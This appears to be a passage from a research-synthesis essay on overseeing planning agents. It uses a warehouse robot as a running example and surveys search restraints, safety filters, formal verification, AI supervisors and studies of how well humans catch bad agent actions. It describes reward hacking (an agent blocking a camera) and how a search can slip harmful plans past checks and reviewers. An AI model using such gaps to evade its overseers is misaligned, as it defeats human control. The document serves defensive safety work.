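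MONA also gives up good strategies that overseers can't understand. Farquhar and colleagues think it would be difficult or impossible to learn move 37 with MONA. Filan, who follows computer Go closely, is less sure, because Lee Sedol and the commentators took the move seriously once they saw it. Some of the new openings that Go programs found may be better examples of such strategies, since they make sense only after about ten more moves. Views on the size of this loss are still mostly opinion, and Filan proposes measuring it by training a Go program on approval from a program that plays as well as a strong amateur, to see how far it can surpass its overseer.

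### Looking less far ahead, or trying fewer plans

Engineers can also shorten the *horizon*, the number of steps over which the agent counts rewards. One version of MONA adds the stated rewards for the next M steps to the overseer's approval of the position the agent would reach. In the camera task, the researchers added random errors to the approval and varied M. When the approval was very noisy, an agent with a short horizon couldn't do the task. With a horizon that Lindner recalls as roughly 5 to 15 steps, it behaved as intended, and with a longer one it blocked the camera. Larger errors raised the minimum horizon the agent needed, because it had to look further ahead to make up for the unreliable approval. They hardly changed the maximum safe horizon, because the agent still needed just as many steps to gain reward from blocking the camera.

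Lindner was surprised that the errors did so little damage, but random errors are a mild test. An overseer who liked tidy-looking positions might approve of a box in front of the camera every time. Engineers also can't find the safe range for a real robot this way unless they already know what the cheating looks like.

A longer horizon also doesn't always improve performance. Suppose one route brings rewards of 1, −10 and 100 over three steps, and another brings −1, 10 and −100. An agent that looks one step ahead picks the first route, one that looks two steps ahead picks the second, and one that looks three steps ahead picks the first again. Overseers therefore can't assume that test results at one horizon will hold at another.

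A short horizon removes the reward for preparations that only help later, and it doesn't need as accurate a world model as a long one does. But it doesn't prevent harmful actions that bring a quick reward, such as knocking the box onto the belt, which takes one movement and saves time within seconds. The agent also ignores damage beyond its horizon, so it might leave boxes where they will block tomorrow's delivery. And when a search like MuZero's stops after a few steps, its value network still estimates the reward from everything that follows. If that network has learned to assign a high value to a blocked camera, even a short search will steer the agent towards blocking one.

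A smaller search budget limits how hard the agent selects for high scores. In Tian and colleagues' door task, stopping the search earlier gave better plans. A smaller budget also saves computation and is easy to apply because it needs no ratings from overseers. But it offers little protection when the candidates start as random movements, and none against bad habits the policy has already learned. KataGo even lost to its attacker more often with less search, so overseers should measure the effect of a lower budget before counting it as a safety measure.

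### Choosing among the restraints

Lindner thinks neither quantilizers nor MONA is clearly better in theory, because both have a setting that trades performance for safety, and he would like to see them compared in practice. Until then, overseers can choose between them based on how much harm an accident would do, how well they know the trusted policy, and how much they would gain from an unexpected plan.

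For tolerable accidents, engineers can use the quantilizer's bound to choose q. If the trusted policy breaks a box in 1 of every 10,000 decisions and the warehouse can accept 1 in 1,000, then q should be at least 10%. If an accident could injure somebody, even ten times a very small risk may be too much. The robot should then do only what every plausible description of the workers allows, and otherwise stop and ask. Since nobody can yet build the ideal version of such a robot, engineers would also have to block the most dangerous actions or avoid using search for that task.

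A quantilizer suits a robot that does the same work every day, where overseers have tens of thousands of reviewed decisions to support the bound. It is a poor choice in an unfamiliar building, where an imitation's small probabilities are unreliable, so the robot should search less and consult its overseers more often. If overseers have no trusted policy but can judge single steps, approval like MONA's is more suitable, provided they keep each step small enough to judge. A divergence penalty is reasonable for limiting small departures in familiar situations, with a fixed total budget to guard against large scoring errors.

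Unexpected plans are most useful where mistakes do little harm and somebody can check the results independently, as in Go. A tight restraint in such settings would mostly throw away discoveries. The warehouse could run an unrestrained search in a simulator, try the interesting plans with empty cartons, and train the trusted policy on the ones overseers accept. If this raises an accepted plan's probability under the trusted policy from 0.01% to 10%, a quantilizer with q at 10% can choose that plan every time it scores best, while an unreviewed action still at 0.01% has at most a 0.1% chance of being chosen.

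## Checking plans automatically before they are carried out

Restraints on the search make harmful plans less likely but still possible, so engineers can put a check between the search and the robot's motors. The robot carries out a plan only if the plan passes the check. Otherwise, it takes an action that overseers have already approved, such as leaving the box on the shelf.

### What makes a check independent

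Suppose 5% of the plans that the warehouse robot's search chooses would damage something, and a check misses 10% of harmful plans. If the check's misses are independent of the planner's errors, 0.5% of decisions end in damage. But if the check learned from the same recordings as the world model, it may share the model's errors, such as predicting that a falling box will land upright. It would then accept the harmful plans that the search overrates, and close to 5% of decisions would still end in damage.

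Training the check on different data makes shared errors less likely but doesn't rule them out, since recordings from two warehouses might both show only boxes of books. Engineers should measure the shared errors directly by carrying out some of the search's top-ranked plans in a safe place and counting how many of the harmful ones the check accepts. A miss rate measured on random plans is a poor guide to the miss rate on plans that a search has selected.

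The check must also not influence what the search optimises. Suppose 100 of the candidate plans are harmful but have excellent predicted scores, and the check has a 2% chance of missing each one. There is then an 87% chance that the check mistakenly gives at least one of them a low danger rating. If engineers subtract the danger rating from each plan's score, that plan keeps its excellent score, and the search is likely to choose it. This may be why the round-trip check, which works through the planner's score, helped less when the search ran longer.

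If the check only rejects, the search submits a single plan, and a harmful one gets through 2% of the time. This protection weakens if the search may submit its next-best plan after every rejection. With ten harmful proposals, the chance that at least one gets through is 18%, and with 100 it is again 87%. A limit of three proposals per decision would keep it below 6%. These figures assume that the check's misses are independent across proposals. A search that makes small changes to a rejected plan may need fewer or more attempts to get a harmful plan through. Engineers should also keep rejections out of the planner's training data, because a policy trained to avoid rejection could learn which harmful plans the check misses.

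### Filters that act before an accident becomes unavoidable

A *safety filter* checks each action just before the robot takes it and replaces the action if it could lead to a state where the robot can no longer avoid an accident. For example, once a box hangs too far over the edge of a shelf, the robot can no longer stop it from falling.

Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, built a filter for robots that see through cameras. It uses a method from control theory that gives every state s a safety value:

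V(s) = min[margin(s), highest V that any action can reach from s]

The margin is positive in an acceptable state and negative once an accident has happened. Suppose the overhanging box has a margin of 1, but every action the robot could take leads to a fall, which has a value of −1. The box's safety value is already −1. Before each action, the filter predicts the next state and looks up its value. If the value is above a small threshold, the robot takes the action. Otherwise, a backup policy picks the action with the highest value.

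The filter works on the world model's *latent state*, the list of numbers that represents the scene. People label images that show an accident, a classifier learns the margin from these labels, and a second network learns the safety values by trial and error inside the world model. In a simulated task, a robot arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones without toppling them. The filter cut the share of trials with a toppled block from 36% to 20%, even though the arm's policy had already been trained with a penalty for toppling. In one recorded accident, the safety value turned negative at step 14, when the red blocks began to tip, while the classifier detected an accident only at step 28.

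Nakamura and colleagues used the filter on a real robot arm to stop it from spilling an open bag of Skittles. They had trained the arm's policy on demonstrations with a bag that was secretly sealed, so it learned a careless grip. The arm spilled Skittles in 11 of 15 trials without the filter and 4 of 15 with it, and three of those four spills were a single sweet. The filter did not hinder a second policy that already handled the bag well. It also worked with Skittles bags of other colours, but it failed to prevent spills from two kinds of M&M's bag, which were stiffer. The researchers suspect that the world model could not predict how the stiffer bags would move.

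The filter also needs a world model trained on data that includes some accidents, and adding a rule normally requires training new safety values. *AnySafe* (2025) reduces the need for retraining with a filter that accepts an image of the forbidden outcome at run time. Overseers of the warehouse robot could give such a filter a picture of a tipped carton.

#### When the filter shares the planner's errors

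A safety filter trained inside a world model learns the model's mistakes. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives an example with a simulated car. The world model's training data never showed the car entering a certain forbidden area. When the model had to predict what would happen there, it predicted that the car would be back in a safe place. A filter trained on such predictions would treat driving into the area as harmless.

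One safety filter treats unfamiliar situations as failures to avoid. It identifies them by strong disagreement among an ensemble of models trained to predict the next latent state. In a simulated test, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three so that the top block stayed on the bottom one. Over 1,000 starting positions, 41% of trials failed without a filter, 30% with an ordinary filter and 20% with the new one. The new filter overrode the policy about 38% of the time, compared with 7% for the ordinary one, and left 8% of trials unfinished instead of 1%. It also reduced the number of collapsed towers when a real arm replayed 50 failed attempts at Jenga.

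But the members of an ensemble can agree on a wrong prediction. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) placed a slippery patch in a simulated car's path that made the car move 1.5 times as fast as in training. The ensemble's disagreement stayed low until the car crashed. Their filter instead measures errors after they happen, by comparing the latent state the world model predicted at each step with the one inferred from the new camera image. It then allows for a similar error in the next prediction and uses the lowest safety value within that range, so it becomes more cautious after large errors.

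Cao and Bansal tested their method on a real arm that tips a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. When the world model received delayed images, the method rescued twice as many failing attempts as the best competing filter. The method is reactive, as they acknowledge, and offers no formal guarantee of safety. It could help the warehouse robot if earlier movements had gone slightly wrong, but a single shove that knocks a box off the shelf may come without any earlier error as a warning. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) also warns against relying only on the world model's nominal predictions, and its method plans for disturbances to them.

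#### A filter with its own eyes

A more independent design gives the filter its own *encoder*, the network that turns camera images into a latent state. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, tested this on a ball that a planner pushes through a maze. In every episode, they randomly placed a block that the ball's cameras could detect but its position and speed sensors could not. When the filter rejected an action, the ball braked.

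Each filter gave a danger score to 598 hazardous actions it had not trained on, and its rejection threshold was set at the 11th lowest score. A new hazard drawn in the same way then has at most a 2% chance of getting past any given filter.

| Source of the filter's latent state | Safe actions refused | Hazards caused by the block that got through | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model trained without safety labels | 30% | 15% | 39% |
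| World model trained with safety labels | 32% | 12% | 32% |
| Separate encoder trained only on safety labels | 16% | 3% | 72% |

The ordinary world model had discarded information about the block. The researchers prepared 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position. The filter on that model told none of the pairs apart, while the filter with a separate encoder told 86% apart. All three filters met the 2% standard for misses across all hazards combined, so a filter can meet an overall standard and still miss a whole category of accident. Without any filter, the planner also reached 72% of its goals, but 37% of episodes ended against a wall and 11% against the block. The filter with the separate encoder reduced these to 6% and 1%.

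This is good evidence for separate encoders, though it comes from one maze and one world model. The 2% bound also applies only to random actions like those in the data. Mootz and colleagues have not extended it to the actions a planner proposes, which they leave for future work. Those actions are the most likely to exploit the filter's gaps.

### Proving that a plan is safe

A filter calibrated this way will always let some hazards through, and a persistent search may find them. A mathematical proof could leave no such gaps. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues propose to build AI systems around three parts:

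- A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world.
- A *safety specification* describes mathematically which effects are acceptable.
- A *verifier* produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

For the warehouse robot, the specification might forbid letting a box fall more than ten centimetres. The verifier would have to prove that a plan respects this limit for every box weight between 1 and 20 kilograms. It could not prove this for the plan to knock the box onto the belt, however high the plan's predicted score. Even if the search proposed a million plans, none that passed the verifier would break the rule inside the model.

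The usual objection is that the proof is only as reliable as the model. If the model omits the fact that damp cardboard slips from the gripper, the robot can drop a box despite a valid proof that it won't. The specification can also be incomplete, since a limit on dropping boxes does not rule out crushing them. A search can find plans that exploit either gap.

Defenders reply that the model doesn't have to be exact if it allows for a range of conditions. It could include a range of friction that covers damp cardboard, and the proof would then hold across that range. People could examine the model and the specification once instead of every plan, and the robot could stop when its sensors showed something outside the range. This is a good answer for quantities that engineers know about and can measure, but it doesn't help with effects that nobody thought to put in the model. A wider range also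 means rejecting more good plans.

So far, exact results exist mainly for small systems with known physics. Nakamura and colleagues could calculate the true safety values on a grid for a simulated car described by three numbers. The latent state in their simulations had 544 numbers, too many for an exact calculation, so they trained a network to approximate the safety values and gave up the formal guarantee. The approximation kept the car safe from 240 of the 250 starting positions where safety was possible.

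Mootz and colleagues describe a 2025 result for learned models by Lutkus and colleagues, in which checking the latent state keeps the real system safe if the check leaves a margin proportional to the world model's error. A later result adds a second margin, because the encoder may give the same latent state to a safe situation and a dangerous one. Engineers need the true state to calculate either margin, but a robot that relies on cameras doesn't have it. The guarantees that do apply to such robots cover separate components and put no limit on accidents. Seo and colleagues' guarantee limits how often familiar situations count as unfamiliar, and Cao and Bansal's limits how often the world model's error exceeds the filter's allowance.

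### World models that people can read

A world model is easier to examine if it is a computer program. *OPINE-World* (Courtis, Li and Sanner, 2026) describes an agent that uses a language model to write its world model in Python while playing ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games with unexplained rules. With Claude Opus 4.8 as the language model, the score for efficient play rose from 1.5% to 78.4%, and the agent finished 20 of the 25 public games.

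1. The program has to reproduce every result the agent has seen so far. If it gets one wrong, the language model revises it. The software rejects any program that simply looks up the recorded results.
2. A planner searches inside the program for a series of actions that reaches the goal.
3. The agent carries out a few of these actions, comparing each real result with the prediction.
4. When a result differs, the agent discards the rest of the plan and adds the result to the record that future programs must reproduce.

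Stopping when a prediction fails prevents one error from spoiling a long plan, but the system can stop only after taking the step that revealed the error. Suppose the warehouse robot plans to push a box to the edge of the shelf and then shove it onto the belt. If the push moves the box further than predicted, the robot can cancel the shove, but if the model is wrong only about the shove, the box is already falling when the robot detects the error. A physical robot also has to tolerate small mismatches, because no camera image will match a prediction exactly, and a generous tolerance makes it stop later.

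When an agent's rules are readable, an overseer can look for errors in them before the agent takes any step. In one illustration, an agent has tried ten times to move a game character to the right, and the character moved only six times. The games involve no chance, so the agent's rule must lack a condition, in this case whether a wall is in the way. In the robot's program, an overseer might find a rule that a box pushed off the shelf lands upright, with no condition for tall boxes. An overseer can't check the numbers inside a neural network this way. The game-playing agent also keeps notes in plain English about untested ideas, which an overseer could use to see the limits of its knowledge.

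Missing rules are harder to notice than wrong ones. Courtis and colleagues compared the full agent with a version that lacked its guide to exploration, in nine games where their progress differed. The reduced version modelled 96% of the effects it saw, but it saw only 449, while the full agent saw 920. A program can therefore reproduce its entire record and still lack a rule for an action the agent has never tried. The programs may also be harder to read, since the successful ones tended to handle many interacting objects in one shared block of code. The study did not test whether people can find errors in these programs, and its games are far more predictable than cardboard boxes.

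### AI supervisors before irreversible steps

The checks so far need a world model, labelled accidents or a formal specification. A language model can instead read the record of a task and judge the next action with general knowledge. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, tested this in the simulated back office of an online shop, where AI agents handled late deliveries, product recalls and damaged stock. Before every irreversible action, such as a refund, a cancellation or an email, a supervising model received the record of the run so far and the pending action, but no information about how the run would end. It could let the action proceed or, once per run, replace it.

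The simulation could return to any earlier moment, so the researchers measured what each intervention achieved. They let the agent continue five times from the supervisor's replacement action and five times from the agent's original action, then took the difference in success rates and subtracted five points for each intervention. Of the 87 runs, 62 were heading for failure and 25 for success.

| Supervisor | Gain on failing runs (points) | Needless interventions | Average effect on good runs (points) | Net score |
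|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 45.5 | 2 of 25 | +0.8 | 29.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.5 | 3 of 25 | +0.8 | 27.5 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 35.5 | 1 of 25 | 0.0 | 21.7 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 32.9 | 8 of 25 | +0.8 | 19.7 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 30.6 | 3 of 25 | 0.0 | 18.1 |

Needless interventions did no measurable harm on average, apart from the five-point penalty the researchers assigned to them. Usually the supervisor issued a refund or sent an email in place of the agent's own, and the agent then finished the task. This finding may not carry over to physical work, because interrupting a robot that is holding a heavy box could do much more damage.

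The supervisors also look better than they otherwise would because most of the runs were heading for failure. Assuming the same five-point penalty and no effect on good runs, Gemini's supervision would be worth having only if more than about 1 in 100 runs were going to fail. For GPT-6 Luna, which intervened needlessly more often, the threshold is about 1 in 18. Both estimates are rough because they rest on 25 good runs.

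All five supervisors intervened in at least 59 of the 62 failing runs, so the differences between them came mainly from when they intervened and what they did. The clearest case is GPT-6.1 Sol, which raised the success rate on those runs by 30.6 points when it supervised live and by 45.2 points when it could read each whole run and knew that it had failed. During live supervision, it tended to intervene early, and 81% of its interventions made the agent read a document or an order instead of correcting the pending action, so the agent could still make its mistake later. Three other models showed no clear difference between the two tests, so the gap may be specific to GPT-6.1 Sol. It is still a reason to test supervisors live instead of choosing them by how well they explain past failures.

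The two best supervisors were a small open-weight model and one of Google's lighter models, so calling a supervisor before every irreversible step doesn't have to involve a flagship model. But the agents in this test made honest mistakes, so the results don't show how well the supervisors would work against a search that had found plans that look good to them.

### One plan through all the checks

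Suppose the search produces a plan to push a tall carton of glasses to the edge of the shelf and shove it onto the belt. The world model was trained on boxes of books, so it predicts that the carton will land upright. The real carton would tip over and the glasses would break.

1. **Consistency checks.** The round-trip check passes the plan because the world model gets the arm's path right, and an ensemble trained on the same boxes passes it because every member shares the error about the carton.
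2. **A proof.** The specification requires the arm to stay away from people and the belt to carry no more than 30 kilograms. The verifier proves both, correctly, and the plan passes. The proof misses every kind of harm that the specification leaves out.
3. **A review of the program.** If the world model is a program, a second language model can look for rules that go beyond the evidence, as one does in OPINE-World. It may notice that no tall carton appears in the record. It would miss an effect for which the program has no rule at all, such as glass breaking.
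4. **A safety filter.** A filter that relies on the planner's world model predicts the same upright landing and lets the shove through. One with its own encoder, trained on images of tipped cartons, would probably stop it. Either would miss glasses that break inside a carton that lands upright, because the people who labelled the images couldn't see them.
5. **An AI supervisor.** Before the shove, a language model reads the order, sees that the carton contains glasses, and tells the robot to grip it instead. It would miss the danger if the order said only "household goods".
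6. **Stopping on a failed prediction.** If the push leaves the carton leaning further than predicted, the robot cancels the shove. If the push goes as expected, this check has nothing to react to until the carton is falling.

The checks most likely to save the glasses use information the planner never had, such as images of tipped cartons or the text of the order. Adding another source of information would help much more than adding a seventh check trained on the boxes of books. If any check rejects the plan, the robot should carry the carton in the ordinary way, because searching for another quick route would give the planner a second chance to find a gap.

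## Deciding which plans people review, and testing what they catch

Automatic checks leave some plans that only a person can judge, such as a shortcut that works well for a carton of towels but badly for a carton of glasses. No supervisor can study everything a busy robot does, so the warehouse's engineers set rules for which plans a person reviews, decide what that person sees, and record each reviewer's decision with its outcome. They also test how many bad plans the reviewers catch, and repeat the tests when the search changes.

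### What should trigger a review

Surprise, measured by how unlikely an action is under a frozen reference policy, is the natural trigger for human review of a planning agent, because overseers are least likely to have seen the most surprising actions before. Engineers can set the threshold by running the search on stored decisions, counting how many plans each threshold would flag, and choosing one that flags no more plans than reviewers have time to check.

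A second trigger for review is a step that nobody can undo. The robot can pull a carton back from the edge of the shelf, but it can't take back a shove, so people have to review the plan before the shove. A stop button is a poor substitute for that review, and Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, call it an error to treat an available takeover button as proof of effective control. Many routine steps, such as sealing a carton, are also irreversible, and flagging all of them would swamp the reviewers. Engineers could instead use a lower surprise threshold for irreversible steps, say 5 nats rather than 9.

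A person should also review cases where the checks disagree, though not always straight away. If the safety filter accepts a shove and the AI supervisor rejects it, the robot carries the carton as usual, and somebody works out later which check was right. This delays the delivery by a few seconds, but the engineers gradually learn which check to trust for which cartons.

Coding agents already use rules like these. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a coding agent that reads files and edits the user's project without asking, since the user can reverse those edits. A classifier examines riskier actions and blocks those that would cause irreversible loss. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent stops and a person takes over. It would be sensible for a person to take over after repeated rejections in the warehouse too, because they may mean the search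 is getting closer to a bad plan that the checks would miss.

A language model could also choose what people review, but it would miss a lot. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, gave eight models records of real coding sessions, cut off just before the user objected to something, and asked them to name the decision that needed checking. In one session, the agent's clean-up risked deleting data that the user wanted to keep. The models scored between 0.26 and 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1. Grouping the evidence by behaviour raised the scores of seven of the eight, but the best score was still only 0.52.

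Whatever the triggers are, reviewers should also examine a small random sample of the plans that no trigger flagged, because otherwise the warehouse's staff have no way to learn what the triggers miss.

### How well people review agents' work

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands are probably safe, so this rate doesn't prove that users are careless. To test whether people notice dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands, and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic published the figures to support making that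 check the default, and paid testers had less at stake than people working on their own code. Even so, the low catch rate for obvious dangers suggests that reviewers would also miss many subtle ones.

Prompts can also be hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of incidents in which agents mishandled files and listed user review as a contributing factor in 105. In 80 cases, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt showed a command without its effect on the files. The robot's supervisor would have the same difficulty if asked to approve a list of joint angles.

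Giving people more say over the rules may not help. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day. Seven of its 18 actions, such as reading private messages, went beyond the assigned task. People who had to approve every action allowed 40% of these seven, compared with 46% when a model handled the routine actions and passed on the rest. Another group first wrote standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and private data. They chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved 67% of the out-of-task actions that the rules sent back to them. Some approvals were reasonable, such as letting the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which nearly everybody did. But an "ask me" rule gives little protection if people usually say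 yes, so the warehouse should forbid the actions it would never accept.

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied errors that were harder to catch. Thirty-six people used a coding agent that sometimes wrote code with a hidden defect. The code passed the visible tests, and the instructions warned that those tests covered only basic functions. Participants fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 on the others. Reviewers' stated confidence is therefore a poor way to find their mistakes, and the time they spend is more informative.

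A visible failure made people more careful, but apparently not for long. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the defect came right after a task with an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. With only 11 defects in the second group, the size of the drop is very uncertain.

#### Approving a whole plan

People seem to examine plans more closely than single commands. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of permission requests, though the figures don't show whether they reject the right ones. *PACE-SIMS* (2026) describes a laboratory agent that proposes measurements for a scientific instrument and waits for approval. One review, over twelve turns of discussion, corrected several errors, including a setting that would have locked the instrument out of every sample position.

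In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) tested 248 people on six everyday tasks, such as booking flights and paying by credit card. Involving users in planning and execution helped them repair imperfect plans, but it did not align their trust with whether the outcome was correct. The researchers suspect that plausible plans misled people. Involvement also made the work more tiring and, in some tasks, made the plan worse.

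In *Waypoint*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) interviewed ten software practitioners about reviewing agents' plans. Six skimmed the plans, limited their time on them or went straight past them, and five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand. They often expected to inspect the code afterwards or be able to reverse it. That can be a good reason to accept a plan in software, but not when the plan could make a carton fall, because the fall can't be undone. The researchers then built a tool that lets developers question individual assumptions and add success tests to a plan. In a trial with 16 developers, people using the tool addressed the software's behaviour more often and felt more in control, but took longer.

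#### What happens to oversight over time

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at the researchers' own company. They found four forms of oversight work:

- *A priori control* means setting limits before the agent starts.
- *Co-planning* means working out the plan with the agent.
- *Real-time monitoring* means watching the agent act.
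- *Post hoc review* means checking the result.

Developers aimed for efficient rather than perfect oversight. Some assumed that passing tests guaranteed correct code, and some assumed that the plan accurately described what the agent would do. For a planning robot, setting limits means restricting the search, and it is the only one of the four approaches that doesn't depend on somebody paying attention at the right moment.

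Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that supervising agents erodes the skills that supervision requires. As an agent does more of the work, people get less practice and lose track of the details, so they are least prepared when they have to step in. The paper is a position statement that draws on decades of automation research. It reports no new experiment and doesn't measure how fast supervisors of today's agents decline. Even without that measurement, its remedies are easy enough to be worth adopting. They include deliberate pauses before important decisions, rotating reviewers, training people to notice fatigue, and keeping up their practical skills, which the robot's reviewers could do by spending some of their shifts packing boxes.

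*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested three ways of summarising an agent's work. Twelve employees of a technology company used the summaries to judge a web-browsing agent's answers. They recognised 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a text that linked to evidence, and 65% with a list of requirements and assumptions. The comparison is rough because the questions differed between the summaries.

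| Study | What people had to catch | Share caught or refused |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A dangerous command among ordinary prompts | 14% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | A hidden defect in code that passed its tests | 39% |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues | A wrong answer, with three kinds of summary | 39%, 52%, 65% |
| Yan | Actions beyond the task, under three permission designs | 60%, 54%, 33% |

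These studies concern language-model agents in general. None of them varied the amount of search or asked people to judge plans that a search had selected for high scores. Catch rates for such plans could well be lower, because the search favours plans whose predicted results look good. They could also be higher if reviewers see fewer plans and get better information about each.

### What the reviewer should see

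A planner has one advantage over most agents here, which is that its search has already compared the alternatives and stored their scores. Software can turn this record into a review package without asking a language model to explain the choice. For the tall carton of glasses, it might look like this:

| Part of the package | What the supervisor reads |
|---|---|
| Reason for the review | Very unusual for the reviewed policy (9.2 nats); the last step can't be undone |
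| Plan | Push the carton to the edge of the shelf, then shove it onto the belt |
| Predicted result | Lands upright and reaches the pallet in 15 seconds; no carton this tall in the training data |
| Rejected alternatives | Grip the sides, 40 seconds; grip from above, 44 seconds |
| Why the usual action lost | 25 seconds slower; the score counts nothing except time |
| How to undo it | Pull the carton back after the push; impossible after the shove |
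| Information the planner didn't use | The order lists 24 wine glasses |

The most useful line is often the reason the usual action lost. Here the supervisor learns from it that the shove's only advantage is 25 seconds, and that the score would be the same if every glass broke. If the usual action had lost because the model predicted a collision with a person, the supervisor would judge the plan quite differently.

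As with the SmartVault, a supervisor who sees only a forecast can judge the plan only by how the forecast looks. The review package therefore also needs the text of the order and a note on what the training data lacked.

The participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' studies valued lists of assumptions and wanted to see alternatives. Many had accepted wrong answers because the agent's process seemed reasonable. But when the researchers built a fuller interface around requirements and assumptions, accuracy barely changed, at 77% compared with 73%. People found errors faster, in about 230 seconds instead of 271, but were more confident when they missed one. The interface marked requirements with green ticks, some of them wrongly. A review package should therefore show the evidence for each entry and let the reviewer judge whether it is correct. The package in the table is a proposal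 that the warehouse would have to test.

*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) recommends that an approval request show the system's own warning before anything the agent has written, because the agent may explain a dangerous command calmly. Anthropic's automatic check removes the agent's explanations altogether, so that the agent can't use them to get an action approved. The check was worse at catching overeager actions when its input included the agent's messages and tool outputs.

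#### What to record

Each record should contain the package as the reviewer saw it, the decision and the reason for it, the time spent, the search budget, and the versions of the policy, world model and evaluator. Somebody adds the outcome once it is known. If the supervisor never answers, the robot leaves the carton on the shelf, and the record shows that nobody decided.

It should also state what the approval covers. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) gives a good example from an automated laboratory, where the approval card lists the samples the agent may use, the objective, the number of injections and the method. One signature covers the whole series of experiments, and software checks every later step against those limits. In the warehouse, approval to shove one carton of towels should not become permission to shove cartons in general.

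*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar arrangement for agents that run computer networks. For each level of authority, a written contract sets the permitted tools, the required evidence, the independent checks, the spending limits and the way to reverse a change. The paper is a survey, and the researchers label the proposal as their own synthesis, so it has not yet been shown to work in operation.

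Training the robot on these approvals is risky. If tired reviewers approve bad plans, the policy learns to make such plans routinely. Mitchell and colleagues also describe this feedback loop. It is safer to train only on plans whose results somebody has inspected.

### Reviewing imagined futures before deployment

People can also review plans before the robot carries out any. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019) proposed a way to do this in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*. Their method, ReQueST, turns the search into a tool for finding out what people want:

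1. A world model learns from recorded behaviour how the environment responds.
2. The search generates imagined sequences of events inside that model. It looks for some that the current evaluator rates very highly, some that it rates very badly, some on which several copies of the evaluator disagree, and some unlike anything rated before.
3. A person labels what happens in them as good, neutral or unsafe.
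4. The evaluator trains on the labels, and the cycle repeats before the agent acts for real.

The highly rated sequences are the most relevant to specification gaming. They show what a planner would do with the present evaluator, so people can find a flaw before the planner acts on it. In a navigation task and a car-racing game, the method produced evaluators that worked better in new situations than those from earlier methods, and it corrected reward hacking before deployment. But those experiments used simulated people with access to the true objective.

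Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) replaced them with human contractors in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*. The world model learned from the contractors' safe demonstrations of a three-dimensional object-collection task, and the contractors then gave feedback on imagined behaviour. The resulting agent behaved unsafely about a tenth as often as one trained by ordinary reinforcement learning. This is direct evidence, though from a simulated world, that human review of a world model's predictions can improve a planner's objective.

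ReQueST can't correct the world model's errors. If the model predicts that every carton will land upright, reviewers will label the shove as good, and more labels will only increase the evaluator's confidence in that judgment. The warehouse would first have to add real or simulated falls to the training data. An hour spent labelling predicted deliveries could then remove a flaw that would otherwise produce bad plans every day.

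### One day's review, worked through

This example uses invented numbers to show where bad plans get through. A warehouse's robots produce 2,000 plans a day. The triggers flag 3% of them, or 60 plans, and 5% of those are bad. Of the 1,940 unflagged plans, 0.1% are bad. Reviewers examine every flagged plan and catch 60% of the bad ones.

- Bad plans among the flagged: 60 × 5% = 3
- Bad plans among the rest: 1,940 × 0.1% = 1.94
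- Bad plans that reviewers catch: 3 × 60% = 1.8

The reviewers therefore catch about 1.8 of 4.9 bad plans, or 36%, and the robots carry out the other 3.1. The triggers work well by most standards, since a flagged plan is 50 times as likely to be bad as an unflagged one. But so many plans are unflagged that they still include two fifths of the bad ones.

| Change | Bad plans caught by people | Bad plans carried out |
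|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 | 3.1 |
| Review 60 more plans, chosen at random | 1.8 | 3.1 |
| Better triggers: the 60 flagged plans include 80% of the bad ones | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| Better review: people catch 80% of flagged bad plans | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| Better triggers and better review together | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| Perfect review of the flagged plans | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Halve the number of bad plans before review | 0.9 | 1.6 |

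Halving the number of bad plans before review helps most, even though people then catch fewer. It helps more than perfect reviewers would because it also reduces bad plans among those nobody reviews. A tighter restraint on the search or an automatic check with its own source of information could achieve this. If that check also rejected 2% of good plans, about 40 deliveries a day would each take 25 seconds longer, a total of about 17 minutes.

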